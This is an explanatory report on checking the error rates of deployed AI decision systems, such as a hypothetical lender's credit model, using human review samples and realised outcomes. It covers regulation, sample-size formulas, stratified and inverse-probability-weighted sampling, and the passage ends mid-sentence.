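# Checking deployed AI decisions with human review samples and eventual outcomes

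## Deployed decisions, human reviews and realised outcomes

Banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to recommend decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or whom to invite to an interview. An organisation that runs such a system has two main ways to find out how often it is wrong, and neither can replace the other because they measure different things. People can re-examine a selection of its decisions, called the review sample, and judge whether each recommendation was right. The organisation can also wait for the realised outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan or how well a hired person did the job, and compare it with the recommendation.

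### Why a test before deployment does not settle the matter

Developers normally test a system before anyone relies on it. For a credit model, they run old applications through it and compare its predictions with the repayments on file. The test shows how the model would have done with those applicants, in that economy, with the data as the lender then recorded them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real use. AI systems can also give different outputs for the same input, so even a case from the test may come out differently later.

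*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways the data change after a medical prediction model is deployed, all of which have counterparts in lending. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of cases. For example, a lender opens a branch in a university town and younger people apply, but an applicant with a given income and debt is as likely to repay as before. Label shift is a change in how common each result is, as when there are more defaulters than last year but their profile is the same. Concept drift is a change in how likely each result is for given features. For example, after a rise in interest rates, applicants with an income and debt load that used to carry a 5% risk of default may now have an 8% risk. If x is the applicant's features and y is the result, covariate shift changes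 p(x) but not p(y | x), while concept drift changes p(y | x).

A lender can detect covariate shift in application forms on the day they arrive, though the shift may do no harm. Pure concept drift doesn't change what the forms look like, so the lender needs to know who repaid to measure it. Dolin and colleagues stress that such outcomes are often late, expensive or missing, and that an average can hide a decline in one group. Staff behaviour changes too. Loan officers who challenged a new system's decisions in its first month may accept them all without question by the sixth.

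Published follow-ups are rare even in medicine, where regulators formally examine products before sale. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. That figure is based on public approval summaries, 62 of 692 of which described a prospective surveillance study, so it may understate what manufacturers do in private. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main measure that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. They note that the FDA also has monitoring channels the public cannot see.

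The same article cites the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert system widely used in American hospitals, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. A hospital could have counted the alerts from its own logs, but to count the misses it had to establish which patients had sepsis.

### An invented lender

The worked numbers come from a hypothetical consumer lender that receives 10,000 loan applications a month. Its AI system estimates each applicant's probability of default, applies the lender's written credit policy, and recommends approval for 6,000 applicants and rejection for 4,000. Two assumptions keep the arithmetic simple: loan officers follow every recommendation, and every approved applicant takes the loan. Staff re-examine 500 of the decisions each month. The lender counts only defaults that happen within 12 months of the loan, and 5%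 of approved loans default, or 300 of each month's 6,000.

### The three records

For each application the lender can keep up to three records.

One record holds the AI's recommendation and the final action. Lenders need both because loan officers sometimes override recommendations, and with only the final action a lender can't distinguish a bad recommendation from a bad override. The same record should include the predicted probability, the model version and the data as the system received them. From this record alone, the lender can work out the system's approval rate and how often staff disagree with it, and check whether either figure has jumped since last month, but can't determine whether the recommendations were good.

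The second record is the reviewer's judgment. A reviewer reads the application, applies the organisation's written standard and says what the recommendation should have been. A decision error is a recommendation that differs from the one the standard would give if applied correctly. For example, if the standard requires proof of two years' income, recommending approval for an applicant who supplied proof of only one year's is a decision error, even if the borrower later repays in full. Reviews take days and work for rejections as well as approvals. Reviewers also make mistakes, so their judgments measure decision error imperfectly.

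Realised outcomes come last and show how accurate the predictions were. Prediction error is the gap between the probability a model predicts for a group of cases and the frequency observed in that group. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% risk of default and 80 of them default. The observed frequency is 8%, so the prediction error is three percentage points. The definition needs a group because a single loan either defaults or does not. For the lender, outcomes arrive late and cover only approved applicants. By the time one month's cohort has run its 12 months, the lender has issued another 72,000 loans. The 4,000 rejected applicants never get the chance to repay or default, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

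A loan can default even if approving it was the right decision. A lender that correctly approved 6,000 loans, each with a 5% risk of default, should still expect about 300 defaults.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading it can be to treat every default as a decision error. If 120 of 6,000 approved loans (2%) breached the credit policy and each had a 15% risk of default, about 18 of them would default. If there were 300 defaults in total, the other 282 would come from the 5,880 approvals that followed the policy. An investigator would therefore misclassify 282 correct decisions as errors and miss 102 of the 120 real errors, because those borrowers repaid.

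The two kinds of error can also occur separately. If the policy is to approve anyone with a predicted risk below 6%, a careful reviewer will pass the approvals of all the 1,000 borrowers with a predicted risk of 5%, even though their loans default at 8%. The decisions followed the policy, but the risk estimate was wrong. In the opposite case, the system skips an affordability check that the policy requires, but defaults match the forecast because the economy does well. A reviewer would find the missing check in the first file, but the outcomes would not reveal it. Reviewers can therefore check whether the system applied the standard correctly, but the lender needs outcomes to test whether its predictions were right. Over time, outcomes also give the lender some evidence on whether the standard itself makes sense.

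### Bias, sampling error and the 95% confidence interval

The lender reviews 500 decisions to estimate the error rate across 10,000. Suppose the reviewers find 20 decision errors, or 4%. That estimate can differ from the true rate for two different reasons.

Sampling error is the luck of the draw. Another 500 decisions, drawn in the same way from the same month, might have contained 15 errors or 26. Larger samples reduce it. For a simple random sample, in which every decision has the same chance of selection, a common approximation to the 95% confidence interval is

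p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the error rate in the sample and n the number of reviews. With p = 0.04 and n = 500 the margin is about 1.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from 2.3% to 5.7%, or from roughly 230 to 570 wrong recommendations in the month. The "95%" describes the method: if the lender drew many samples this way and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. The lender does not know whether this month's interval is one of them.

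Bias is a persistent error in one direction, and collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it. Suppose 2% of the month's 6,000 approvals and 7% of its 4,000 rejections are wrong. That makes 120 wrong approvals and 280 wrong rejections, or 4% of all decisions. Now suppose the reviewers check only approvals, perhaps because those are the decisions on which the lender can lose money. Over four months they check 2,000 approvals, find about 40 errors and report an error rate of 2%, with an interval from about 1.4% to 2.6%. This interval is much narrower than the one from 500 random reviews, but it excludes the true error rate of 4% for all decisions. A confidence interval of this sort accounts only for sampling error, not for bias from the choice of cases or from reviewers who tend to agree with the machine.

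Chance also affects outcomes, even though the lender counts every default rather than a sample. If each of 6,000 loans has an independent 5% risk of default, the number of defaults will fall between about 267 and 333 in about 95% of cohorts. A month with 320 defaults is therefore weak evidence of trouble. Real loans are less independent, since a factory closure or a recession affects many borrowers at once, so default counts vary more than this calculation suggests.

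### What regulators and standards bodies expect

The EU's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to a list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment and the credit scoring of individuals. Once a high-risk system is in use, Article 72 requires its provider to run a monitoring system that collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's lifetime, in proportion to the risks, according to the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* page. The provider is generally the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The invented lender would be both if it built its own model. If it bought one, the vendor would have the Article 72 duty, and the lender's default records would be among the data that deployers may supply.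 Giving a loan officer the final say does not change the classification, because under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk.

These duties are not yet fully in force. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU published on 24 July 2026, postponed the main requirements for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 72 is in a different chapter from those requirements, but it requires the provider to check compliance with them, so in practice the later date seems to apply to Article 72 too.

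The Omnibus also dropped the plan for a binding template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead adopt guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027, and none had appeared by early October 2026. Spain's AI supervisory agency already has a guide, which recommends continuous indicators with automated alerts, plus periodic accuracy tests, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*. Financial institutions may build the Article 72 elements into monitoring systems they already run under financial services law, if the level of protection is equivalent.

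Guidance for American banks is less binding. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the two other federal banking agencies, replaced SR 11-7 of 2011 on 17 April. It keeps outcomes analysis, the comparison of a model's outputs with real-world results, and describes ongoing monitoring as a check on whether a model still performs as expected when clients, data or markets change. It applies the same ideas to vendor models. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but the agencies can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

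The guidance covers statistical models and conventional AI models, but excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks of several steps with some independence). It therefore applies to a regression model that a bank uses to score applicants, but not to a language model that reads applications and recommends decisions. Under the guidance, the bank's general risk practices should still determine the controls on the language model. The exclusion is odd for monitoring purposes, since a lender can compare recommendations with defaults whatever kind of model produced them. The agencies may revisit it. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's bulletin announcing the change, promises a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

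NIST's AI 800-4 imposes no duties. It collects difficulties reported by practitioners at three workshops in 2025 and in 87 papers. It focuses mostly on generative AI, though Rao and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning. Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods and good sets of correct answers to check against, and that they struggled to follow performance over long periods and detect gradual decline. One complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. These are participants' opinions, and the report does not measure how common each problem is. Participants also asked for baselines, and for thresholds at which a deviation should trigger a review or correction. None of these documents provides such numbers for a lender, which has to decide for itself which error rate to track and how precisely to measure it.

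## Which error rate to measure and how many decisions to review

An error rate is a fraction, so the lender must choose the denominator before sampling. The sampling frame is the complete list of decisions from which an organisation draws its review sample. For the lender, this is the list of the month's 10,000 recommendations. A decision missing from the list cannot enter the sample, however large the sample is.

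### The sampling frame

Organisations often leave rejections out of their review samples, as American unemployment insurance did for years. According to Vroman's *The Incidence and Cost of Wrongfully Denied Unemployment Benefits*, the Department of Labor audited random samples of benefit payments from 1987, mainly to find overpayments, but nobody knew how often states wrongly denied benefits to people who qualified. A pilot in five states sampled denials in 1997–98, and regular audits of denials began in August 2001, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. States now normally review 480 payments a year (360 in the ten smallest states) and 150 denials of each of three types.

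Hiring software can reject people without recording a rejection. If a system ranks 800 applicants and the recruiter reads only the top 50, the other 750 have been turned down in practice, and the employer should list them as rejections.

Whether to include a withdrawn application depends on when the applicant withdrew. SNAP, the US food-aid programme, requires states to check samples of their decisions, and its rules, in eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling*, exclude households that withdrew before the agency decided. The lender can likewise exclude applicants who left before the AI made a recommendation. Those who withdrew afterwards should stay in the sampling frame, because there is a recommendation to check and it may have been a bad one that made them leave. SNAP also excludes households under active investigation for intentional violations. A lender that copied this rule would drop its suspected-fraud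 files, where mistakes may well be more common, and should at least report how many files it left out.

The sampling frame should also include cases in which a loan officer overrode the AI. Suppose, contrary to the earlier simplification, that officers overrode 200 of the month's 10,000 recommendations, and that 100 of those 200 were among the 410 wrong recommendations. If the lender left out the overridden cases, it would find 310 errors in 9,800 decisions, or 3.2%, which is lower than the system's true error rate of 4.1% because it excludes the mistakes staff caught. The reviewer should judge the recommendation and the final action separately, which gives one error rate for the system and another for the system and staff together.

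The lender also has to define what counts as one decision. An applicant who corrects a typing error and resubmits twice has received three recommendations. Under the SNAP rules, a state lists each denial separately, even if one household receives several in a month. This works for measuring how often the system is wrong, but it makes frequent applicants more likely to be selected. The unemployment audits have the same problem with payments. The U.S. Department of Labor warns that people who claim for longer are more likely to enter the sample, which can distort estimates of claimants' characteristics. To estimate the share of people who suffered an error, the lender should list applicants instead, or weight the results to account for repeat applications.

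### What to log at the time of the decision

Each line of the frame needs an identifier that links to the full record of the decision. Besides the inputs, score, model version, recommendation and final action already mentioned, the record should include the date, the version of the credit policy in force, and the branch or template involved. If an officer overrode the recommendation, the record should also include the reason.

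The lender can't reliably reconstruct these details later. Credit files change, and a reviewer who sees an updated file may blame the system for ignoring a debt that nobody had reported at the time. Rerunning the model may not reproduce the original answer either. The unemployment auditors deal with changing information by recording 15 items, such as past wages, both as they stood before the investigation and as the investigator found them.

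Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe struggled with logs scattered across separate infrastructure. The lender may have the application form, the credit-bureau data and the officer's decision in three different systems. A simple monthly check is to compare the number of lines in the frame with the number of applications received, and the number of approvals with the number of loans in the accounts. An unexplained gap of 300 applications could hide almost as many errors as the whole review is likely to find in a month, so the lender should resolve it before drawing the sample.

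### Choosing the target

From here on, the example month has 410 decision errors. Wrongful approvals stay at 120, and wrongful rejections rise by ten to 290. The lender doesn't know these figures and wants to estimate them. It could calculate several error rates, depending on the denominator.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall decision error rate | 410 / 10,000 | 4.1% |
| Wrongful approvals as a share of approvals | 120 / 6,000 | 2.0% |
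| Wrongful rejections as a share of rejections | 290 / 4,000 | 7.25% |
| Wrongful rejections as a share of applicants who met the policy | 290 / 6,170 | 4.7% |

The overall error rate can stay the same while the system gets much worse for applicants. If next month has 20 wrongful approvals and 390 wrongful rejections, the overall error rate is still 4.1%, but almost 10% of rejections are now wrong.

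When a process selects few people, a low overall error rate can hide the fact that it rejects most of the qualified ones. Suppose an employer's system invites 200 of 10,000 job applicants to interview, ten of them wrongly, and rejects 300 people who met the written criteria. Its overall error rate is 3.1%, and about 3.1% of its rejections are wrong. But 490 applicants met the criteria, and the system rejected 300 of them, or 61%. When qualified people are rare among a very large number of rejections, the employer should report the share of qualified people the system rejected.

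An organization can't measure the share of good cases its AI system finds by reviewing only the cases the system selected. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical conference at which AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers and human experts accept 120 of the 200. The AI reviewers found every acceptable paper if none of the other 800 is good enough, but only 120 of 920, or 13%, if all of them are. The acceptance rate is 60% in both cases. Overlap between the AI reviewers' choices narrows this range, but only under an assumption about how their choices are related. By reviewing 192 of the 800 unchosen papers, experts could estimate the share of acceptable papers among the 800 to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

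The definition of an error can matter even more than the denominator. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, reports official audit results for people whom California denied benefits because their past earnings were too low. Auditors found some kind of error in 97.45% of those denials, but only 25.58% of the denials were improper, meaning that the worker was entitled to benefits. In nearly three quarters of the faulty denials, the state had mishandled a required check of an alternative earnings period, but the worker would not have qualified anyway.

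Only the improper denials count as decision errors here. The lender should still record faulty reasoning behind correct results, since the same fault may produce a wrong result for another applicant. It can also grade errors by severity. Fannie Mae's *QC Self Assessment Worksheet* (2025), a checklist for lenders that sell loans to the US mortgage company, includes a target defect rate for at least the most severe category.

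Another option is to weight errors by dollar amount. SNAP reports a payment error rate in money terms, which includes both overpayments and underpayments. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) reports a rate of 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year. A rate based on counts, such as the active case error rate defined in the Code of Federal Regulations' *7 CFR Part 271*, treats a $5 mistake and a $500 mistake alike. The payment error rate covers households that received benefits, so states draw a separate sample of households that were denied, suspended or terminated, which eCFR's *§ 275.10 Scope and purpose* calls negative cases. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* lists separate goals of 6% for payment errors and 1% for errors in negative cases.

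Suppose a wrongful approval costs the lender $600 in expected losses and a wrongful rejection costs it $200 in lost interest. Wrongful approvals then cost $72,000 a month and wrongful rejections $58,000, which together come to $13 per application. If the lender also counts $300 of harm to each person wrongly rejected, wrongful rejections cost $145,000, about twice as much as wrongful approvals. The lender can't use statistics to decide whether to include that $300. A sensible choice is to track the two kinds of error separately and publish any cost weights, so that others can recalculate the total with their own.

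The lender may also need each rate by group, such as age band or region, but each group's rate is based on fewer reviews than the overall rate.

### Sample size for a given margin

Each review gives a 1 for an error or a 0 for a correct recommendation, so the average of n independent results has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Multiplying the square root of that by 1.96 gives the margin d of the 95% confidence interval introduced earlier:

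d = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of reviews needed for a chosen margin:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Digital Inventory of Cultural Heritage & Traditional Knowledge* (2026) proposes the same formula for human audits of an AI system that decides what to publish in an Indonesian digital library.

If the true error rate is 4.1%, the lender's 500 reviews give a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. Reducing the margin to one point would take 3.84 × 0.041 × 0.959 / 0.01², or about 1,510 reviews. Reducing it to half a point would take four times as many, about 6,040.

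These figures assume an unlimited supply of decisions. The lender has 10,000, and once it has checked 1,510 of them, it no longer has to guess about those. The finite-population correction takes this into account. For a list of N decisions, the required number falls to

n / (1 + (n − 1)/N),

which here is about 1,310. At half an hour per file, that is 655 hours a month, or roughly four full-time reviewers.

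The correction matters most for small organisations. A lender with 1,000 applications a month and the same error rate would need to review about 600 files, more than half of the total, for a one-point margin of error. A lender with 100,000 applications would need to review about 1,490, or 1.5%. Rules that require reviewing a fixed percentage of files therefore give small lenders very little precision and make large ones review more files than they need to.

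Fannie Mae's *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026) lets lenders review either a random 10% of each month's loans or a statistical sample with 95% confidence, 2% precision and what Fannie Mae calls a "statistical statement of six months". With 6,000 loans a month, the invented lender would review 3,600 in six months under the 10% rule. If the second option means a margin of error of two percentage points for six months of loans combined, and 2% of loans have defects, the formula gives a sample of only about 190 loans. But that margin is as large as the defect rate itself, so the sample could show little more than that defects are uncommon. Under an earlier version of Fannie Mae's guide, lenders had to document the population size, precision, expected defect rate and confidence level they used, and anyone reading a reported defect rate needs the same details.

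Fannie Mae's rule covers completed loans. For rejected mortgage applications, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) requires lenders to review a random statistical sample every month, according to the handbook text in ACES's *Operational Compliance* (2015). An earlier HUD handbook specified 10% of rejections or a sample with 95% confidence and 2% precision, according to National Mortgage Professional's *The Importance of Quality Control*. With 7.25% of its 4,000 rejections wrong, the invented lender would need to review about 560 of them for a two-point margin of error, more than the 400 that a 10% rule would require. Its current sample of 500 decisions includes only about 200 rejections, which gives its estimate of the wrongful rejection rate a margin of about 3.6 points.

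Some programmes set minimum numbers instead. A state with a monthly SNAP caseload of 60,000 or more must review at least 2,400 active cases a year, and one with 5,000 or more negative cases a month must review at least 800 of those. According to the eCFR, a state can reduce these minimums to 1,020 and 680 if it agrees not to challenge its error rate because of the sample size. In effect, a state that does fewer reviews accepts the risk that its sample will overstate its error rate by chance.

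The formula requires a value for p, the quantity the lender is trying to find. The lender can use last month's estimate or, to be safe, a higher figure. Planning for 6% instead of 4.1% raises the one-point requirement from 1,310 to about 1,780 reviews. The formula also assumes every reviewer's verdict is correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that if reviewers' reliability is unknown, a single verdict per case generally can't establish the true accuracy without further assumptions, however many cases they review.

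### Rare errors and small groups

The ± formula works badly when the sample contains only a few errors. If reviewers find two errors in 300 files, it gives 0.7% plus or minus 0.9 points, an interval that starts below zero. If they find none, the margin is zero, even though 300 files can't prove that the system never makes a mistake.

An exact interval avoids this by using the binomial distribution directly. For two errors in a sample of 300, it runs from about 0.08% to 2.4%. If the true error rate were at the upper limit, a sample of that size would contain two or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the lower limit, the sample would contain two or more only 2.5% of the time. The Wilson interval, an easily calculated approximation that also stays above zero, gives 0.2% to 2.4%.

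When a sample of n reviews contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is almost exactly 3/n for large n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of finding no errors when the true error rate is p, equal to 5% and solving for p. If the lender finds no errors in 300 reviews, the upper limit is about 1%, or about 100 wrong recommendations a month.

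*RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a study of an AI system that classifies defects in industrial surfaces, shows that a perfect record can be weak evidence of a low error rate. The system made automated decisions only when its confidence was at least 90%, which happened for 33 of 270 test images, and all 33 were correct. The exact 95% interval for its accuracy on such decisions still runs from about 89.4% to 100%, which allows an error rate of up to 10.6%. That interval puts 2.5% in each tail. The limit would be 8.7% with the full 5% in one tail, as in the rule of three.

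The same problem affects small groups of applicants. If 25 of the lender's 500 reviews come from one group and reviewers find no errors among them, the upper limit on the group's error rate is about 11%, nearly three times the overall error rate. The lender therefore can't claim that the system treats this group as well as everyone else. To lower the limit to 1%, the lender would need about 300 error-free reviews from the group, which would require a simple random sample of 6,000 decisions. Sampling small groups more heavily is more practical.

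Simple random sampling is also inefficient when a system is very accurate. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested methods for estimating a deployed classifier's error rate with a limited number of labels. On one of their datasets, a proprietary set of 342,035 cases, the classifier's error rate was 0.44%. A random sample of 500 of those cases would contain about two errors on average, and about one sample in nine would contain none. Estimating the error rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take roughly 16,000 reviews.

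### Detecting a change between two months

Suppose the lender's true error rate rises from 4.1% to 6%, which means 190 more wrong recommendations a month. To detect the rise, the lender has to compare estimates from two months, and both have sampling error. It therefore needs more reviews than it would to estimate either month's rate to within 1.9 points.

The usual plan sets two probabilities. The lender accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of reviews needed in each month is approximately

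n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.041 and p₂ = 0.06, the lender needs about 2,080 reviews in each month. This calculation omits the finite-population correction because the lender wants to know whether the system has become less accurate, and not just whether two particular lists of 10,000 decisions differ.

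With 500 reviews a month, the power is about 28%, so the lender would miss this deterioration more than two-thirds of the time. The error rate would have to double, to about 8.4%, before a comparison of two months had an 80% chance of detecting the change. A manager who reads "no significant change" in a monthly report should ask how large a change the sample could have detected. The lender could pool four months of reviews and compare them with the previous four, which gives nearly enough data but delays the answer. Testing every month would also make the chance of at least one false alarm in a year higher than the 5% chance for a single test.

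### Clustered decisions

The formulas so far treat each review as a separate piece of evidence, but errors often share a cause. A branch may scan payslips badly, so the system misreads income on many of its applications, or a recruiter may use one screening template with a faulty criterion for 40 vacancies. Once a reviewer has found the fault in a few of those files, reviewing the rest adds little information about the system as a whole.

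The design effect measures the loss. HUD (2010) defines it as the variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a random sample of the same size would give. For clusters of equal size, it is approximately

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of reviews per cluster and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike decisions in the same cluster are. If errors are no more alike within a branch than between branches, ρ is 0 and nothing is lost. If every decision in a branch is right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and each branch counts as a single observation.

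Suppose the lender picks 20 branches at random and reviews 25 decisions in each, so that its staff don't have to collect files from every branch. With ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2. The 500 reviews then give about as much precision as 227 independent ones, and the margin grows from 1.7 to 2.6 points. Even a weak correlation can widen the margin this much when there are many reviews per branch. Reviewing five decisions in each of 100 branches would reduce the design effect to 1.2.

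In a study of errors in tenants' rents, HUD assumed a design effect of 2.0, based on past experience. It calculated that random sampling would require slightly fewer than 400 cases per housing programme, so it set the sample at 800. Unequal weights can also increase the sample needed. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Denied Claims Accuracy Rates Report*, a specimen for an unnamed state in 2002, shows that 13.7% of one type of denial were improper, with a margin of 6 points from 178 reviews. The formula for simple random sampling gives a margin of 5 points, so the design effect was about 1.4, probably because states sample every week and weight the results by the number of denials in each week.

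A lender that draws 500 individual decisions at random from a month's full list doesn't need the correction when estimating that month's error rate, even if half the errors come from one branch, because every decision had the same chance of selection. Comparing months is harder because a faulty template could add 100 errors in May and none in June, which is more variation than the power calculation allows for. Reviewing more decisions each month would give more precise error rates for those two months, but the lender needs data from more months to learn how much its error rate normally varies.

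## How to select the decisions for review

The lender has a complete list of the month's 10,000 recommendations but only has time to review 500, so it has to choose which ones. A decision's inclusion probability is the chance that it enters the sample. These probabilities can differ between decisions, as long as the lender knows them and none is zero.

In the example month, the lender groups its recommendations by how far the predicted risk of default is from the approval threshold. It knows the size of each group from its logs but must estimate the error rates from reviews.

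| Group | Decisions | True error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear approvals | 5,000 | 1% | 50 |
| Borderline cases | 2,000 | 15% | 300 |
| Clear rejections | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |
| All | 10,000 | 4.1% | 410 |

### Simple random sampling

In a simple random sample of 500 from 10,000 decisions, every decision has an inclusion probability of 5%, and the estimated error rate is the share of reviews that find an error. The estimate's standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is 0.89 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin of 1.7 points calculated earlier.

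With this design, the lender doesn't have to guess where the errors are, and an outsider can check the result with a calculator. The lender can also take every 20th decision on the list, starting from a random point. This works about as well unless the list has a repeating pattern, such as batches of 20 that always start with the largest loan.

### Stratified sampling

A simple random sample of 500 will contain about 100 borderline cases, but by chance it could easily contain 85 or 115. Since most of the errors are borderline cases, that alone moves the estimate. Stratified sampling removes this source of luck by fixing the number of reviews in each group, or stratum. Under proportional allocation, each stratum's share of the reviews equals its share of the decisions, so the lender reviews 250 clear approvals, 100 borderline cases and 150 clear rejections. The estimate is

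p̂ = Σ Wₕ p̂ₕ,

where Wₕ is stratum h's share of all decisions and p̂ₕ is the error rate found in its reviews. The standard error is √(Σ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ), where nₕ is the number of reviews in the stratum. For the lender this is 0.85 points, hardly better than simple random sampling. Most of the luck lies in which borderline cases the lender happens to pick, and fixing their number at 100 does nothing about that.

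Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives more reviews to strata that are large or have more varied results:

nₕ = n × WₕSₕ / Σ WₖSₖ, with Sₕ = √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)).

A stratum in which almost every decision is right has a small S and needs few reviews. The borderline stratum has an S of 0.36, compared with 0.10 for clear approvals, so it gets the most reviews even though it is the smallest.

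| Design | Clear approvals | Borderline cases | Clear rejections | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 250 | about 100 | about 150 | 0.89 points |
| Proportional | 250 | 100 | 150 | 0.85 points |
| Neyman | 152 | 219 | 129 | 0.73 points |

To match the Neyman design, a simple random sample would need about 740 reviews.

The formula requires the error rates that the lender is trying to find. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring because estimating each stratum's variance would itself take many labelled cases. That is a good objection to using it in a one-off audit, but a lender that reviews decisions every month can use earlier results. Rough guesses are often good enough. For example, if the lender believed that only 0.1% of clear approvals were wrong, it would review 61 of them, and the standard error would still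 be 0.84 points.

A bigger risk is that the system gets worse in a stratum the lender no longer watches closely. If the error rate for clear approvals rose from 1% to 5%, the Neyman sample would have a standard error of 1.07 points, no better than that of a simple random sample. Setting a minimum sample size for each stratum, such as half its proportional share, is a sensible precaution.

Strata also help the lender measure particular error rates. The borderline stratum contains 1,000 approvals, 70 of them wrong, and 1,000 rejections, 230 of them wrong. Separating these approvals and rejections into two strata and recalculating the allocation reduces the overall standard error only slightly, to 0.71 points. The margin of error for the wrongful rejection rate falls from 3.6 points in a simple random sample to about 2.7 with the original Neyman allocation and about 2.5 after the split.

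The same approach works for small groups of applicants. A group that makes up 5% of applications would get about 25 reviews in a simple random sample. If the lender makes the group a stratum, reviews 100 of its cases and finds no errors, the upper limit on the group's error rate is about 3%, compared with 11% if 25 reviews found no errors. That leaves 400 reviews for the other 95% of applicants, and the overall standard error rises only from 0.89 to about 0.95 percentage points.

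### Inverse-probability weighting

The Neyman sample has a far higher share of borderline cases than the full list, so its error rate overstates the true rate. On average, it will contain about 37 errors: 1.5 among clear approvals, 33 among borderline cases and 2.6 among clear rejections. Dividing 37 by 500 gives 7.4%, nearly twice the true rate of 4.1%.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by weighting each reviewed case by one divided by its probability of selection. A clear approval had a 152 in 5,000 chance of selection, so each one reviewed counts as 32.9 decisions. Each borderline case counts as 9.1 and each clear rejection as 23.3. With these weights, the expected errors are 50 among clear approvals, 300 among borderline cases and 60 among clear rejections, or 410 in total.

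The general formula, known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, works for any set of inclusion probabilities:

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ zᵢ/πᵢ.

The sum runs over the reviewed cases, zᵢ is 1 if decision i was wrong and 0 if it was right, and πᵢ is its inclusion probability. A wrong decision with a 1 in 20 chance of selection counts as 20 errors when it is selected, so it contributes one error on average, which is correct. A wrong decision that can't be selected always contributes zero, whatever the weighting.

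The lender should store each case's inclusion probability when it draws the sample. If it switches from simple random to Neyman sampling and an analyst doesn't weight each case by the inverse of that probability, the error rate will seem to jump from 4.1% to 7.4% even though the true rate hasn't changed.

Weights also show how much the estimate depends on a few cases. One extra error among the reviewed clear approvals adds 33 errors to the estimated total and raises the estimated error rate by a third of a percentage point.

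### Sampling in proportion to exposure or risk

The lender can also set a separate inclusion probability for each decision, for example based on exposure, meaning how much depends on the decision. If the probability is proportional to the loan amount, so that a $40,000 application is eight times as likely to be sampled as a $5,000 one, the unweighted share of errors in the sample estimates the share of loan dollars that received a wrong recommendation. To estimate the share of decisions that were wrong, the lender must weight each case by one divided by the loan amount.

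The lender can also base each decision's chance of review on risk, so that decisions that look more likely to be wrong are more likely to be reviewed. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The risk score can be crude, such as how close the predicted probability is to the approval threshold. A poor score doesn't bias the estimate, because the weights correct for whatever probabilities the lender used, but it can make the estimate very unstable. For example, if a confident approval had a 1 in 1,000 chance of review and a reviewer finds that it was wrong, it counts as 1,000 errors. In a month with 10,000 decisions, that adds ten points to the estimated error rate. In most months no such case turns up, and the estimate is somewhat too low.

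A simple protection against very large weights is to choose half the reviews at random from the full list and half by risk. With 250 random draws, every decision has at least a 2.5% chance of selection, so no weight can exceed 40.

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used risk-based sampling daily for over a year, according to Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The company estimates what share of each day's views went to content that broke a given policy. Each item's chance of selection in a single draw is proportional to

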